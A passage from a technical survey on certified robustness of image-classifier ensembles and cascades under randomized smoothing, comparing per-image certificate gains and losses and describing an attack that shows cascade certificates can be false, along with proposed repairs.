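| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 4.1% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 3.3% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 10.2% | 1.4% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The worst and best members in the table can be different networks for different images.

Uniform reductions were much rarer than in the simulation, occurring on 33 to 41 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 51 of the 500 ImageNet images. Members disagreed on all of these images, as Proposition 5 requires. Only seven images, all from ImageNet, showed a uniform improvement, and their gaps were far below the limit in Proposition 3. On the remaining images, about 96% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for ImageNet, the ensemble's gap was between those of its worst and best members.

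These rates also limit how many images can lose a certificate that all the members had. If every member is certified at an image for some radius and the ensemble is not, then the ensemble's radius is smaller than every member's, so the image is a uniform reduction. At any given radius, this can have happened on at most about 4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet ones.

ImageNet's rate may have been higher because it has 1,000 classes. With more classes, ensemble members have more ways to disagree on the top class, which permits reductions, and more possible runners-up, which permits improvements. But the ImageNet ensemble also had half as many members, and it is easier to fall below the smallest of three gaps than below the smallest of six. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

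### Is one member better than the ensemble?

Petrov and colleagues also compared each ensemble with one fixed member. The ensemble had the larger gap on only 35.5%, 43.7% and 47.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, from the lowest noise level to the highest, and on 43.2% of the ImageNet images. (The match with the simulation's 43.2% is a coincidence.) They concluded that a single member is the better choice for someone who cares about robustness.

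The average loss was small, however. With L = √(2/(πσ²)), the basic certificate gap / (2L) comes to about 0.63 × σ × gap, which gives these average radii:

| Ensemble | One fixed member | Ensemble average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.357 | 0.345 |

The ensembles lost at most about 4% of a single member's average radius. The amount of noise affected the radius much more. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the CIFAR-10 member's average gap from 0.76 to 0.46 but more than doubled its average radius, because the scores became four times smoother.

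One would also expect a slightly smaller average gap from any ensemble whose members sometimes disagree. With two classes, the ensemble's gap is the absolute value of the average of its members' leads, counting leads for one class as positive and leads for the other as negative. Opposing leads cancel, so the ensemble's gap never exceeds the average of its members' gaps, and it is smaller wherever they disagree. With more classes, the ensemble's gap can exceed that average only when its members do not all have the same two classes in the top two places.

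The averages also include misclassified images. Confident errors raise a member's average gap, and an ensemble that corrects or softens those errors has a lower average gap as a result. Someone choosing between a member and an ensemble would usually care about certified accuracy, which the gaps do not measure.

### Two near-ties

The average loss was small, but individual images could lose nearly all their certified radius. Petrov and colleagues describe two such cases in detail, both from ensembles with σ = 1.

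The CIFAR-10 example is the earlier photograph on which six members split between "horse" and "deer". The members' gaps average 0.19 and the smallest is 0.09, but the ensemble's gap is 0.0069. If every member's runner-up is the other animal, the gaps total about 0.59 on one side and 0.55 on the other. These totals nearly cancel, and the ensemble's gap is their difference divided by six.

The ImageNet example is a picture of a garment whose correct label is "overskirt". The three members predict three different classes, all wrong. The smallest gap among the members is 0.21, and the ensemble's gap is 0.0076.

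| Image | Smallest member gap | Its radius | Ensemble gap | Its radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or deer | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.0069 | 0.0043 |
| Garment | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.0076 | 0.0048 |

The ensemble's certified radius is 13 times smaller than its least robust member's for the first image and 28 times smaller for the second.

If colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, changing one value by one step has size 0.0039, and both ensembles are certified against that change. Changing two values by one step each has size 0.0055, which neither certificate covers. By contrast, the least robust member in the horse-or-deer example is certified against one-step changes to any 200 of the image's 3,072 colour values at once.

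Averaging destroyed no certificate for a correct answer on the garment image, because every member mislabels it. On the animal image, at most one side can be right, so the ensemble may have lost some certificates for the correct label along with those for incorrect ones.

Neither image produces an exact tie. Exact ties are hard to recognize because smoothed scores are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Distinguishing a gap of 0.0069 from zero with 95% confidence can take about 80,000 network evaluations across all six members. With fewer evaluations, the class that the ensemble returns may depend on which noise was drawn.

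All four ensembles had some images where the ensemble's gap was practically zero even though every member's gap was well above zero. These images are a subset of the uniform reductions, so they made up at most 3.3% to 4.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10.2% of the ImageNet images. The true share is probably much smaller, because a uniform reduction only requires the ensemble to be slightly worse than its worst member.

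### How far the rates generalize

The samples show that uniform reductions happen but are too small to measure their frequency precisely. Allowing for the random choice of images, the true rates could be about 2% to 5% for the CIFAR-10 ensembles and 8% to 13% for the ImageNet one. The differences between the three noise levels are therefore too small to interpret. Even with no uniform improvement among 1,000 images, the true rate of improvement could be as high as about 0.3%.

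These ranges do not account for how the rates might vary with the training seeds. One research group measured all the rates, each on one set of trained networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 test images that a verifier could certify against changes of up to 0.007 per pixel averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

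Part of that spread comes from the choice of radius. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network with slightly smaller radii could fail on many more images. Horváth and colleagues' networks may also vary less because they were trained on noisy images and certified by smoothing. Petrov and colleagues found similar results whichever member they compared with the ensemble.

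Seeds also complicate the advice to use a single member, because someone has to choose which one. Le and Cao checked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half of their test images also had the most on the other half. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on the digits, but as low as 0.311 on photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost.

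Networks that differ only in their random seeds are also more alike than ensemble members have to be. Engineers can combine different architectures, training sets or training methods, which would probably make members disagree more often on the top class and so make certificate reductions more common. It might also give members different runners-up, which can enlarge a certificate. The measured rates do not show which effect would be larger.

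Larger ensembles would not necessarily remove near-ties. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, note that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can predict different classes for an input because the average lands near a decision boundary. As members are added, the average approaches the one that infinitely many training runs would give, so the prediction becomes more repeatable where that limiting average has a clear winner. But if training runs split evenly between "horse" and "deer" with equal confidence, adding more brings the average closer to a tie. Banerjee and colleagues propose sending inputs with small ensemble margins or unstable predictions to a human expert.

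### The choice of certificate

The radii above all use the Lipschitz constant that *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives for σ = 1. The proof bounds the slope of a smoothed score by the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π), or about 0.8, which allows for functions that range from −1 to 1. Scores range only from 0 to 1, so the constant can be halved, because the steepest case is then a score of 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Every radius in this section could therefore be doubled, but the comparisons would stay the same and the near-ties would still have radii below 0.01.

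The formula of Cohen and colleagues could change the comparisons, because it gives confident predictions much larger radii. As the gap approaches 1 with σ = 1, the radius used here approaches 0.63, while theirs grows without limit. Suppose there are two classes, and one member gives a class a score of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.6. With the Lipschitz constant, the members' radii are 0.61 and 0.13, and the ensemble's is 0.37, exactly their average. With the formula of Cohen and colleagues, the members' radii are 2.33 and 0.25, and the ensemble's is 0.82, about a third below their average of 1.29.

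The average loss from ensembling might therefore look worse under the smoothing formula. The count of uniform reductions would not change with two classes, because a larger gap means a larger radius under either formula. With more classes, the radius also depends on how the remaining score is divided, so the count could rise or fall.

The usual sampling procedure, which Horváth and colleagues also use, would be stricter about near-ties because it abstains unless the leading class's probability is demonstrably above one half. With a gap of 0.0069, the leading score is at most 0.5035, so the ensemble in the horse-or-deer example would almost certainly get no certificate. The procedure would also give no certificate to any member whose leading score is below one half, even if its gap is large.

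### Later measurements

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Petrov and colleagues' per-image count on similar or newer networks. Later work compares certified accuracy over whole test sets, where ensembles sometimes score higher than single classifiers and sometimes lower.

*Certifying Adapters* (2024) provides some support for preferring a single classifier over an ensemble. An adapter is a small trainable module added to an existing network, in this case a vision transformer. On 500 ImageNet images, a single adapter had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of adapters at all three noise levels. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two were nearly equal at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, and the single adapter was better at 1. However, the ensemble worked across several noise levels, and it clearly beat a single adapter trained on a mixture of them.

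In 2026, Sadig and colleagues found that ensembles of five networks certified more images than a single smoothed network at most radii. This does not contradict the 2023 rates, because they smoothed the ensemble as a whole and trained its members differently from the single network. An ensemble can also certify more images overall and still have a smaller radius than every member for a few images.

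## Experiments in which ensembles gain certified robustness

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network separately and then averaged the smoothed scores. Other researchers combine the networks first, then smooth the combination, and mostly report larger certified radii than for a single network.

Horváth and colleagues averaged the raw outputs of networks that differed only in their random seeds, then smoothed the result. Each CIFAR-10 ensemble had ten networks, and each ImageNet ensemble had three. They compared average certified radii on 500 test images per dataset, counting misclassified images as zero.

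| Data and training method | Single network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images and a penalty for inconsistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images and attacks | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, noisy images and a penalty for inconsistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
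| ImageNet, noisy images and attacks | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

Horváth and colleagues summarize the gains as 5% to 21% over the strongest member, although one of their results is only 3%. Networks trained on noisy images alone had the smallest radii to begin with and gained the most. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five members.

Yang and colleagues found a modest gain from averaging three networks. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 21.9% to 24.2%. But a single network trained with MACER, a method that directly enlarges certified radii, reached 23.4% at that radius, and at radius 2 it reached 17.5%, compared with 16.0% for the ensemble. Changing the training method could therefore help about as much as adding two networks.

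### How averaging cancels noise

Averaging the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy of an input can raise pA, the share of copies assigned to the winning class A, and so enlarge the certified radius.

Take one input and two classes, and let the margin be A's raw output minus B's. Across the noisy copies, the margin varies around a mean m with standard deviation s. The network returns A whenever the margin is positive. If the variation follows a normal distribution, this happens with probability

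pA = Φ(m/s),

and the smoothing formula gives a radius of σm/s.

Now average k networks that have the same m and s, and whose margins have correlation ζ across the noisy copies. The mean stays at m, but the variance is multiplied by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, as described earlier. The standard deviation shrinks by the square root of that factor, so the radius grows by

√(k / (1 + ζ(k − 1))).

With ten networks and a correlation of ζ = 0.5, the radius grows by 35%. If σ = 0.5 and m/s = 0.5, then pA rises from 0.69 to 0.75 and the radius from 0.25 to 0.34. More networks add little, because the growth factor cannot exceed 1/√ζ, or 1.41 here.

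Classifying more noisy copies with one network gives a better estimate of pA but leaves pA itself unchanged. In an example from Horváth and colleagues, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by only 28%.

Horváth and colleagues assume a normal distribution for convenience, but they also derive a bound that holds for any distribution with a positive mean margin. With two classes, pA is then at least 1 − s²/m². They checked their other assumptions on 50 small networks and 100 images and found good agreement, especially at low noise.

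The most important assumption here is that the mean margin favours the correct class. If it favours a wrong class, reducing the variation means the ensemble predicts that class more consistently.

The model of Horváth and colleagues also treats differences between training runs as random variation that averaging reduces. Once the networks have been trained, those differences are fixed and determine the ensemble's mean margin. During certification, averaging can cancel only the variation caused by input noise. If one network has a mean margin of 1 and another has −1, their average has a mean margin of zero. If the averaged margin is normally distributed, pA is then one half, however little the margin varies.

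### Why the order matters

Suppose three networks choose between two classes, and each returns A on two thirds of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, each smoothed network has a certified radius of 0.22.

If we smooth the networks separately and average their class frequencies, A's frequency is again two thirds. Choosing one of the networks at random for each noisy copy gives the same frequency, because a random mixture returns A at the weighted average of its members' frequencies. An average cannot exceed the highest frequency among the members, so apart from sampling error, the usual certification procedure never gives such an ensemble a larger radius than its best member.

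If the networks instead vote on each noisy copy before we count classes, the result depends on which copies each network assigns to B:

| Where the networks return B | A's share, smoothing first | A's share, voting first |
|---|---|---|
| Each on a different third of the copies | 67% | 100% |
| All on the same third | 67% | 67% |
| On half the copies, none; on each of the rest, two of the three | 67% | 50% |

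In the first row, the classifiers favor one class two to one, and the vote returns that class on every noisy copy. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the usual procedure would certify a radius of about 1.9.

In the last row, the vote returns each class on half the copies, so its certified radius is zero, even though all three smoothed networks predict A and have positive radii. When smoothed members agree on the top class, their average is guaranteed a positive radius, but an ensemble that votes first and is smoothed afterwards is not.

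The order matters because a vote discards the minority predictions on each copy before the count. Averaging the networks' outputs also reduces each copy to a single class.

Yang and colleagues also analyse an ensemble that smooths each network first and then uses whichever smoothed network is most confident at the input. If the networks agree, the ensemble's guaranteed radius is halfway between the smallest and largest of their radii. A network that predicts a different class from the ensemble is counted as having a negative radius. Two equally robust networks that disagree therefore give (r − r)/2 = 0, so this rule can also leave the ensemble with no certificate.

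They also compare this rule with choosing the more confident of two networks on each noisy copy and smoothing afterwards. Choosing first typically gives the larger radius if it picks the correct network on more than about two thirds of the copies where exactly one network is right. If it picks correctly on at most half of those copies, smoothing first is at least as good.

### Conditions for a gain

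Yang and colleagues describe large margins and diverse gradients as sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble. Their theorem gives two separate conditions. Let m now be the averaged score of the right class minus that of a rival, G the length of this difference's gradient, and β a limit on how fast the gradient of any member's score can change. The ensemble is robust within radius r if, for every rival,

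G ≤ m/r − βr,

and it can be robust only if

G ≤ m/r + βr.

Between these limits, the theorem is inconclusive. For linear scores, β is zero and the conditions coincide. Diverse gradients help because they partly cancel in the average, which makes G smaller.

A corollary shows that if two nearly linear members have equal margins and perpendicular gradients, the ensemble's radius is √2 times the radius r at which both are robust. The gain is the same as in the earlier example, where averaging two members with radii of 2 gave a radius of 2.83.

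The corollary assumes that both members predict the right class and are robust at the input, so it doesn't cover disagreement between them, the only situation in which averaging smoothed members can produce a tie. Exceeding r also doesn't guarantee an improvement on the better member. If the members' radii are 4 and 1, the largest radius at which both are robust is 1, and an ensemble could exceed that while staying below 4.

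The theorem also cannot explain the gain at radius 1.5. For smoothed scores, Yang and colleagues prove that β is at most 2/σ², which is 8 for the σ = 0.5 used there. Since m is at most 1, the sufficient condition with this value of β cannot certify a radius above 0.35. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem becomes coarse at large radii, and they certified their ensembles with the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

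The theory for smoothed networks also averages the scores of networks that have already been smoothed, whereas the experiments combine the networks first and then smooth the result. Yang and colleagues treat the smoothed combination as an approximation of that average. In the three-network example, if each network gives its predicted class a score of 1, the average is 67%, while the smoothed combination can score anywhere from 50% to 100%.

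The theory led to a useful training method, which rewards pairs of networks for large margins and for gradients that cancel, but only on noisy images that both networks classify correctly. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained this way had a certified accuracy of 30.3%, and one of its members reached 28.6% alone. That member therefore achieved 6.7 points of the ensemble's 8.4-point improvement over an ordinary single network. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered ordinary accuracy from 55.2% to 49.8%.

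One result from Yang and colleagues conflicts with their claim that smoothed ensembles are always more certifiably robust than their members. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training, they report an average certified radius of 0.730 for a single network and 0.689 for a plain ensemble. They also report that the ensemble certified slightly more images at every listed radius from 0 to 2. Either the ensemble certified far fewer images than the single network at larger radii, or one of the figures is wrong.

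### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies a vote among slightly altered copies of one trained network. Each query adds random noise to both the network's weights and the input, and the classifier returns the class that comes up most often. A single altered network therefore classifies each noisy input, which amounts to the random choice of members described above rather than the smoothing of a finished vote. In the two-class case, which the paper analyses, the smoothing formula cannot give this classifier a larger radius than its most robust member.

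The paper's main result is an upper limit on the error rate for new inputs that holds even if an attacker changes each input within a certified radius. Both the limit and the radius depend partly on the spectral norms of the network's layers, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. The paper therefore adds a training penalty that keeps these norms small by making the weight vectors within a layer less alike. It reports that the penalty improves certified robustness on a range of datasets, a gain that comes from training rather than voting.

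Sadig and colleagues (2026) combine five networks on each noisy copy and smooth the result. They train each network with a different amount of noise and with labels from a teacher network, softened to a different degree for each. Their ensemble, CEAR, has one version that weights networks by certified accuracy and another that uses the geometric median. They compare both with a single smoothed network and with the 2020 method *Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*. A selection of their certified accuracies shows how mixed the results are:

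| Data, noise and radius | Single network | 2020 ensemble | CEAR, weighted | CEAR, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1, radius 1 | 11% | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits, σ = 0.5, radius 1 | 77% | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Handwritten digits, σ = 0.5, radius 1.5 | 39% | 50% | 58% | 44% |
| TinyImageNet, σ = 0.125, radius 0.3 | 13% | 18% | 26% | 25% |

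The weighted version did best at large radii and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At smaller radii on the digits, it could do worse than even the single network. Much of its advantage seems to come from varying the training noise across networks. When Sadig and colleagues trained all five networks with the same amount of noise, certified accuracy in the first row fell from 20% to 15%, slightly below that of the 2020 ensemble.

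The experiments compare the ensemble with a separately trained network, not with its own members, so the results do not isolate the effect of combining classifiers. At least one baseline figure is also wrong. On TinyImageNet with σ = 0.25, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, which is impossible because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

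### Average gains and individual losses

The gains reported by Horváth and colleagues do not contradict the losses reported by Petrov and colleagues, because the two groups combined and smoothed in opposite orders and measured different things. Petrov and colleagues counted uniform reductions on individual images, whether or not any prediction was correct. Horváth and colleagues averaged radii and gave no credit for wrong predictions.

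An ensemble's average certified radius can rise even when some images lose nearly all of theirs. If the radius grows by 0.1 on 96 of every 100 images and shrinks by 1 on the other four, the average still rises by 0.056. Correcting a misclassified image also adds its whole new radius to the total being averaged, because errors count as zero.

Combining the classifiers before smoothing does not remove zero certificates either. Under Gaussian noise, the class frequencies change continuously as the input moves, so a smoothed ensemble that predicts more than one class still has inputs where its two leading classes tie. At those inputs pA = pB, so the smoothing formula gives a radius of zero.

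In the earlier example on a line, f1 changes its prediction at −3, f2 at 3 and their equal-weight average at 0. If we smooth f1 and f2 separately, each still has a radius of 3 at x = 0. If we average them first and then add noise, half the noisy copies fall on each side of 0, so pA = pB = 1/2 and the certified radius is zero. The true radius is also zero, because a small step to either side decides the class.

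The order does affect the certificate close to the tie. With σ = 1, the results at x = 0.1 are:

| Classifier | A's share of noisy copies | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| f1, smoothed | 99.90% | 3.1 |
| f2, smoothed | 0.19% | 2.9 |
| Smoothed first, then averaged | 50.04% | 0.001 |
| Averaged first, then smoothed | 53.98% | 0.1 |

Both ensembles have their boundary at 0, so their true radius is 0.1. Averaging first certifies all of it, and smoothing first certifies about 1% of it. The difference also affects how many noisy copies certification needs. At 99.9% confidence, about 1,500 are typically enough to show that A's share exceeds one half when it is 53.98%, compared with about 12 million when it is 50.04%. Even the better ensemble has 1/29 the radius of its less robust member.

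## Attacks on cascades of certified classifiers

A sound method gives an averaged ensemble a small certificate, or none, at an input where the ensemble is fragile. A cascade returns the answer and certificate of its first certified member, so it can be just as fragile and still return the full radius. That certificate is valid for the member but not necessarily for the cascade.

### Why cascades looked safe

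The rule resembles a safe one. If one classifier has several certificates at an input, each proved by a different method, they all describe the same function, so the largest is as valid as the smallest. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, use this for randomized smoothing. They estimate the class frequencies once, put them into three different radius formulas and keep the largest result. On ImageNet with σ = 2, this raised the median certified radius from 1.49 with the formula of Cohen and colleagues to 1.76, although the better of the other two formulas reached 1.75 alone. The extra formulas add almost no computation, because nearly all of it goes into classifying noisy copies. They also add no risk of error, because all three use the same confidence bounds.

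A cascade takes its certificates from different classifiers. Training a network to be certifiable restrains it so strongly that many of its filters shrink to zero, which leaves much of its capacity unused. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) therefore trained each later network only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 to each colour value, a single network misclassified or failed to certify 46.1% of test images, compared with a declared 36.4% for the cascade. The cascade's ordinary error was higher, at 35.9% compared with 31.7% for the single network.

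The declared figure relies on a proof that the member used at x makes the same prediction throughout the ball, but this proof does not guarantee that the cascade uses the same member throughout the ball. At a nearby input, that member may lose its certificate, in which case the cascade moves on to a later member, or an earlier member may gain a certificate and be used instead.

### A false certificate

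Suppose the input is a single number and the required radius is 1. Member A predicts class 1 for inputs below 0 and class 2 otherwise. Member B does the same with a threshold of 5. The cascade tries A first.

At x = 1, both members are certified. A predicts class 2 everywhere from 0 to 2, and B predicts class 1 there. Since A comes first, the cascade returns class 2 with a declared radius of 1. At x = 0.99, the ball of radius 1 extends down to −0.01, where A predicts class 1, so A has no certificate. The cascade moves on to B and returns class 1, again with a declared radius of 1. It also returns class 1 at inputs arbitrarily close to 1 from below, so its true radius at x = 1 is zero.

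This cascade predicts class 1 below 1 and class 2 from 1 up. Its boundary is at the edge of the region where A is certified, one unit from A's own boundary and four from B's. The cascade returns a radius of 1 at every input on the line, because B is certified wherever A is not. A classifier that predicts two classes cannot have that radius everywhere, and here the radius is false for every input from 0 up to, but not including, 2. Trying B first only moves the boundary to 4.

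Mangal and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 2.8) that a cascade's certificates can be false even if every member's certifier is sound. The proof uses two members and two inputs, x and x′, no further apart than the required radius. At x, the first member has no certificate and the second certifies class y. At x′, the first member certifies a different class, y′. The cascade therefore returns y at x, with a certificate, and y′ at x′. Both members' guarantees still hold. The second predicts y at x′, as its certificate at x requires, but the cascade stops before reaching it. In the example, x is 0.99 and x′ is 1.

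The proof uses only predictions and certificates, so making the members' scores smoother does not help. Agreement would help, because if every member is certified for the same class at x, the cascade predicts that class throughout the ball, whichever member it uses. In the example, this holds for x ≥ 6.

If all members of a cascade predict y at x, no certified prediction at a nearby x′ can be a different class, even if only one member is certified at x. Suppose a member is certified at x′ for class y′. Its certificate also covers x, because the distance is the same in both directions. The member must therefore predict y′ at x as well, so y′ is y. The cascade's output can change only at an x′ where no member is certified. There, the cascade defined by Mangal and colleagues returns its last member's uncertified prediction, which may be a different class. The original version by Wong and colleagues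 returns "no certificate" instead, so it cannot return another class near x if the members agree at x.

### What the attack found

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had published, each with two to seven networks of the same design. Eight of the cascades classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and seven classify photographs from CIFAR-10.

For each test image, the attack searches within the declared radius for a changed image on which a different member decides the answer. It looks for a change that leaves the earlier members uncertified while a member that disagrees with the cascade returns a certified prediction. It also tries to leave every member before the last uncertified and make the last one predict another class. Except for the last, members that already agree with the cascade are not worth targeting, for the reason just given.

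| Cascade and allowed change | Best member, certified | Cascade, declared | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per colour value | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |
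| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

The first two numeric columns give certified accuracy, and the last gives the share of images that the cascade still classified correctly after the attack. In the first row, the cascade declared slightly more images certified than its best member did, but for 89% of them the attack found a differently classified image within the declared radius. In the last row, the attack succeeded for only 2.7%.

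Each successful attack is a counterexample to robustness, so the cascade's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. The first cascade is robust and correct on at most 11.17% of the digits, while its best member is provably robust and correct on 95.54%.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a cascade is robust at that input, so a better search could further lower the upper limit on its robust accuracy. To save time, the attack used a faster approximation of the members' certifiers. When Mangal and colleagues used the real certifiers on one MNIST cascade, its accuracy under attack fell from 7.67% to 4.93%.

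On CIFAR-10, the last cascade's 57.17% is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and its best member's 50.26% is a lower limit, so either could be more robust than the other. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" below the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, and all seven are on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 attack proves that the declared certificates are unsound but leaves open whether cascading made the classifier less robust.

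### Why the damage varies

The number of members does not explain the difference between datasets. Two MNIST cascades with only three networks lost 85% and 89% of their declared certificates, while a CIFAR-10 cascade with six lost 2.7%. The size of the allowed change fits better. Changes of up to 0.1 in each of a digit's 784 pixels can add up to a Euclidean length of 2.8. Putting all the limits on this scale gives:

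| Data and allowed change | Greatest Euclidean length | Declared certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 36/255 | 0.14 | 3–4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per colour value | 0.43 | 10–12% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.58 | 1.58 | 41–52% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 1.74 | 16–18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 2.8 | 82–89% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 8.4 | 85–89% |

The pattern has one exception. Most of the large changes are to digits, so the pattern may be due to the dataset rather than the size of the change.

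A more direct explanation would involve two quantities that Mangal and colleagues did not report. One is the number of images that the first member certifies at the required radius but not at twice that radius. If the first member's certified radius is at least twice the required one, and shrinks by no more than the distance moved, as the basic Lipschitz certificate does, then that member stays certified throughout the ball of the required radius and the cascade always returns its prediction. An attacker can therefore make the cascade skip the first member only on images where that member's certified radius is less than twice the required one.

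The other quantity is how often the later members would then give a different answer. On MNIST they may do so very often. In the first cascade, the best network certifies about 95% of digits, so the later ones probably trained on a small and unusual remainder. An equal vote of its six members was right on only 62% of digits, although the best member alone was right on 99%. But a small remainder cannot fully explain the vulnerability, because the cascades for changes of 0.3 per pixel were just as vulnerable, even though their best member left more than 40% of digits uncertified.

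The lowest figures may also reflect a weak search. For CIFAR-10 with changes limited by Euclidean length, Mangal and colleagues list 100 search steps of size 0.0003. If that is the length of each step, the search could move at most 0.03 from its starting point, about a fifth of the allowed 0.14. In every other setting, the steps could add up to more than the allowed distance. The 57.17% in the earlier table may therefore be well above the cascade's true robust accuracy.

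Mangal and colleagues also built cascades from the networks they had trained on the full data for their voting tests. The reported certified accuracy of these cascades was also higher than that of their best members, for example 55.49% compared with 46.43% on CIFAR-10. These networks probably agree more often, which should make false certificates rarer, but nobody appears to have attacked these cascades.

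### Repairs

A certificate for a cascade has to cover both the choice of member and that member's answer. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) proposed a design of this kind before the attack. For each input, a separate rule chooses between a certified network and a more accurate one that has no certificate. The result counts as certified only if the choice and the certified network's answer are both provably constant.

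Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the design to randomized smoothing. They smooth the selection rule too, compute a radius for it and return

certified radius = min(radius of the choice, radius of the answer).

This gives the right result for the two-member example. The choice between A and B changes at x = 1, so the choice and the cascade both have radius zero there. If the method cannot certify the choice at all, it returns a class only when both networks agree on it. On ImageNet, one such combination had an ordinary accuracy of 80.0% and a certified accuracy of 28.2% at radius 1. The certified network alone had 57.2% and 42.2%, so the combination raised ordinary accuracy by 22.8 percentage points and lowered certified accuracy by 14.0.

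Jeong and Shin (2023) repair the cascade itself in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Their cascade combines smoothed classifiers that use different amounts of noise. It starts with the noisiest and accepts its answer only if the winning class's share of noisy copies exceeds a threshold. To certify the result, they also bound what the skipped classifiers could return on nearby inputs.

Suppose the threshold is one half. The first member, with σ = 1, classifies 40% of the noisy copies as B, and no class has a majority, so the cascade skips it. The second member, with σ = 0.25, classifies 99% as A. Alone, the second member has a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 0.58. But B's share in the first member could reach one half at a distance of Φ⁻¹(0.6), or 0.25, and the first member would then answer B. The cascade's valid radius is therefore 0.25. If B's share had been 20%, it could not have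 reached one half until a distance of 0.84, and the cascade's radius would have remained 0.58.

Several methods for smoothing a single network made a closely related mistake. They chose a different amount of noise for each input and then applied the usual formula, which assumes the same noise throughout the ball. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the method certifies one class at (50, 0) over a range that includes (0, 0), where the classifier returns another class. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* still warned about the problem in 2025.

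*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem in the same way as Horváth and colleagues. One smoothed classifier chooses the noise level, a second classifies the input with that noise, and the certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. The risks of error add up, so each step is allowed half of the total risk. The method needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that vary the noise. The first classifier can also choose between separately trained networks, so the method is a sound replacement for a cascade.

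Mangal and colleagues count the method in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) among the unsound cascades, but the paper's main theorem limits the failure rate over a distribution of inputs and does not certify individual ones. A member answers at a changed input z only if it predicts the same class for every original input that an attacker could have turned into z. Any answer it gives is therefore its own prediction for the true original. If that prediction is right, an attacker can make the member abstain but cannot make it return a wrong class.

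The theorem requires each member to be robust at twice the intended radius on at least a share β of the inputs that its predecessors leave, and to be wrong on at most a share e of them. With T members, the failure rate is at most

e/β + (1 − β)^T.

With β = 10%, e = 0.5% and 30 members, the formula gives 9.2%. Blum and colleagues also prove that robustness at the intended radius alone is not enough when β is one half or less. In practice, the error rate may be the hard condition to meet. The CIFAR-10 networks in the attacked cascades were wrong on at least 30% of test images, and with e = 30% and β = 10% the formula gives no guarantee.

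None of these repairs restores the cascade figures from 2018. The best-known figure, 36.4% for CIFAR-10, has no valid proof, and the attack has not been run on that cascade because the public collection contains only one of its networks. The 46.1% for a single network in the same paper is unaffected.

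## What is known about systems in use

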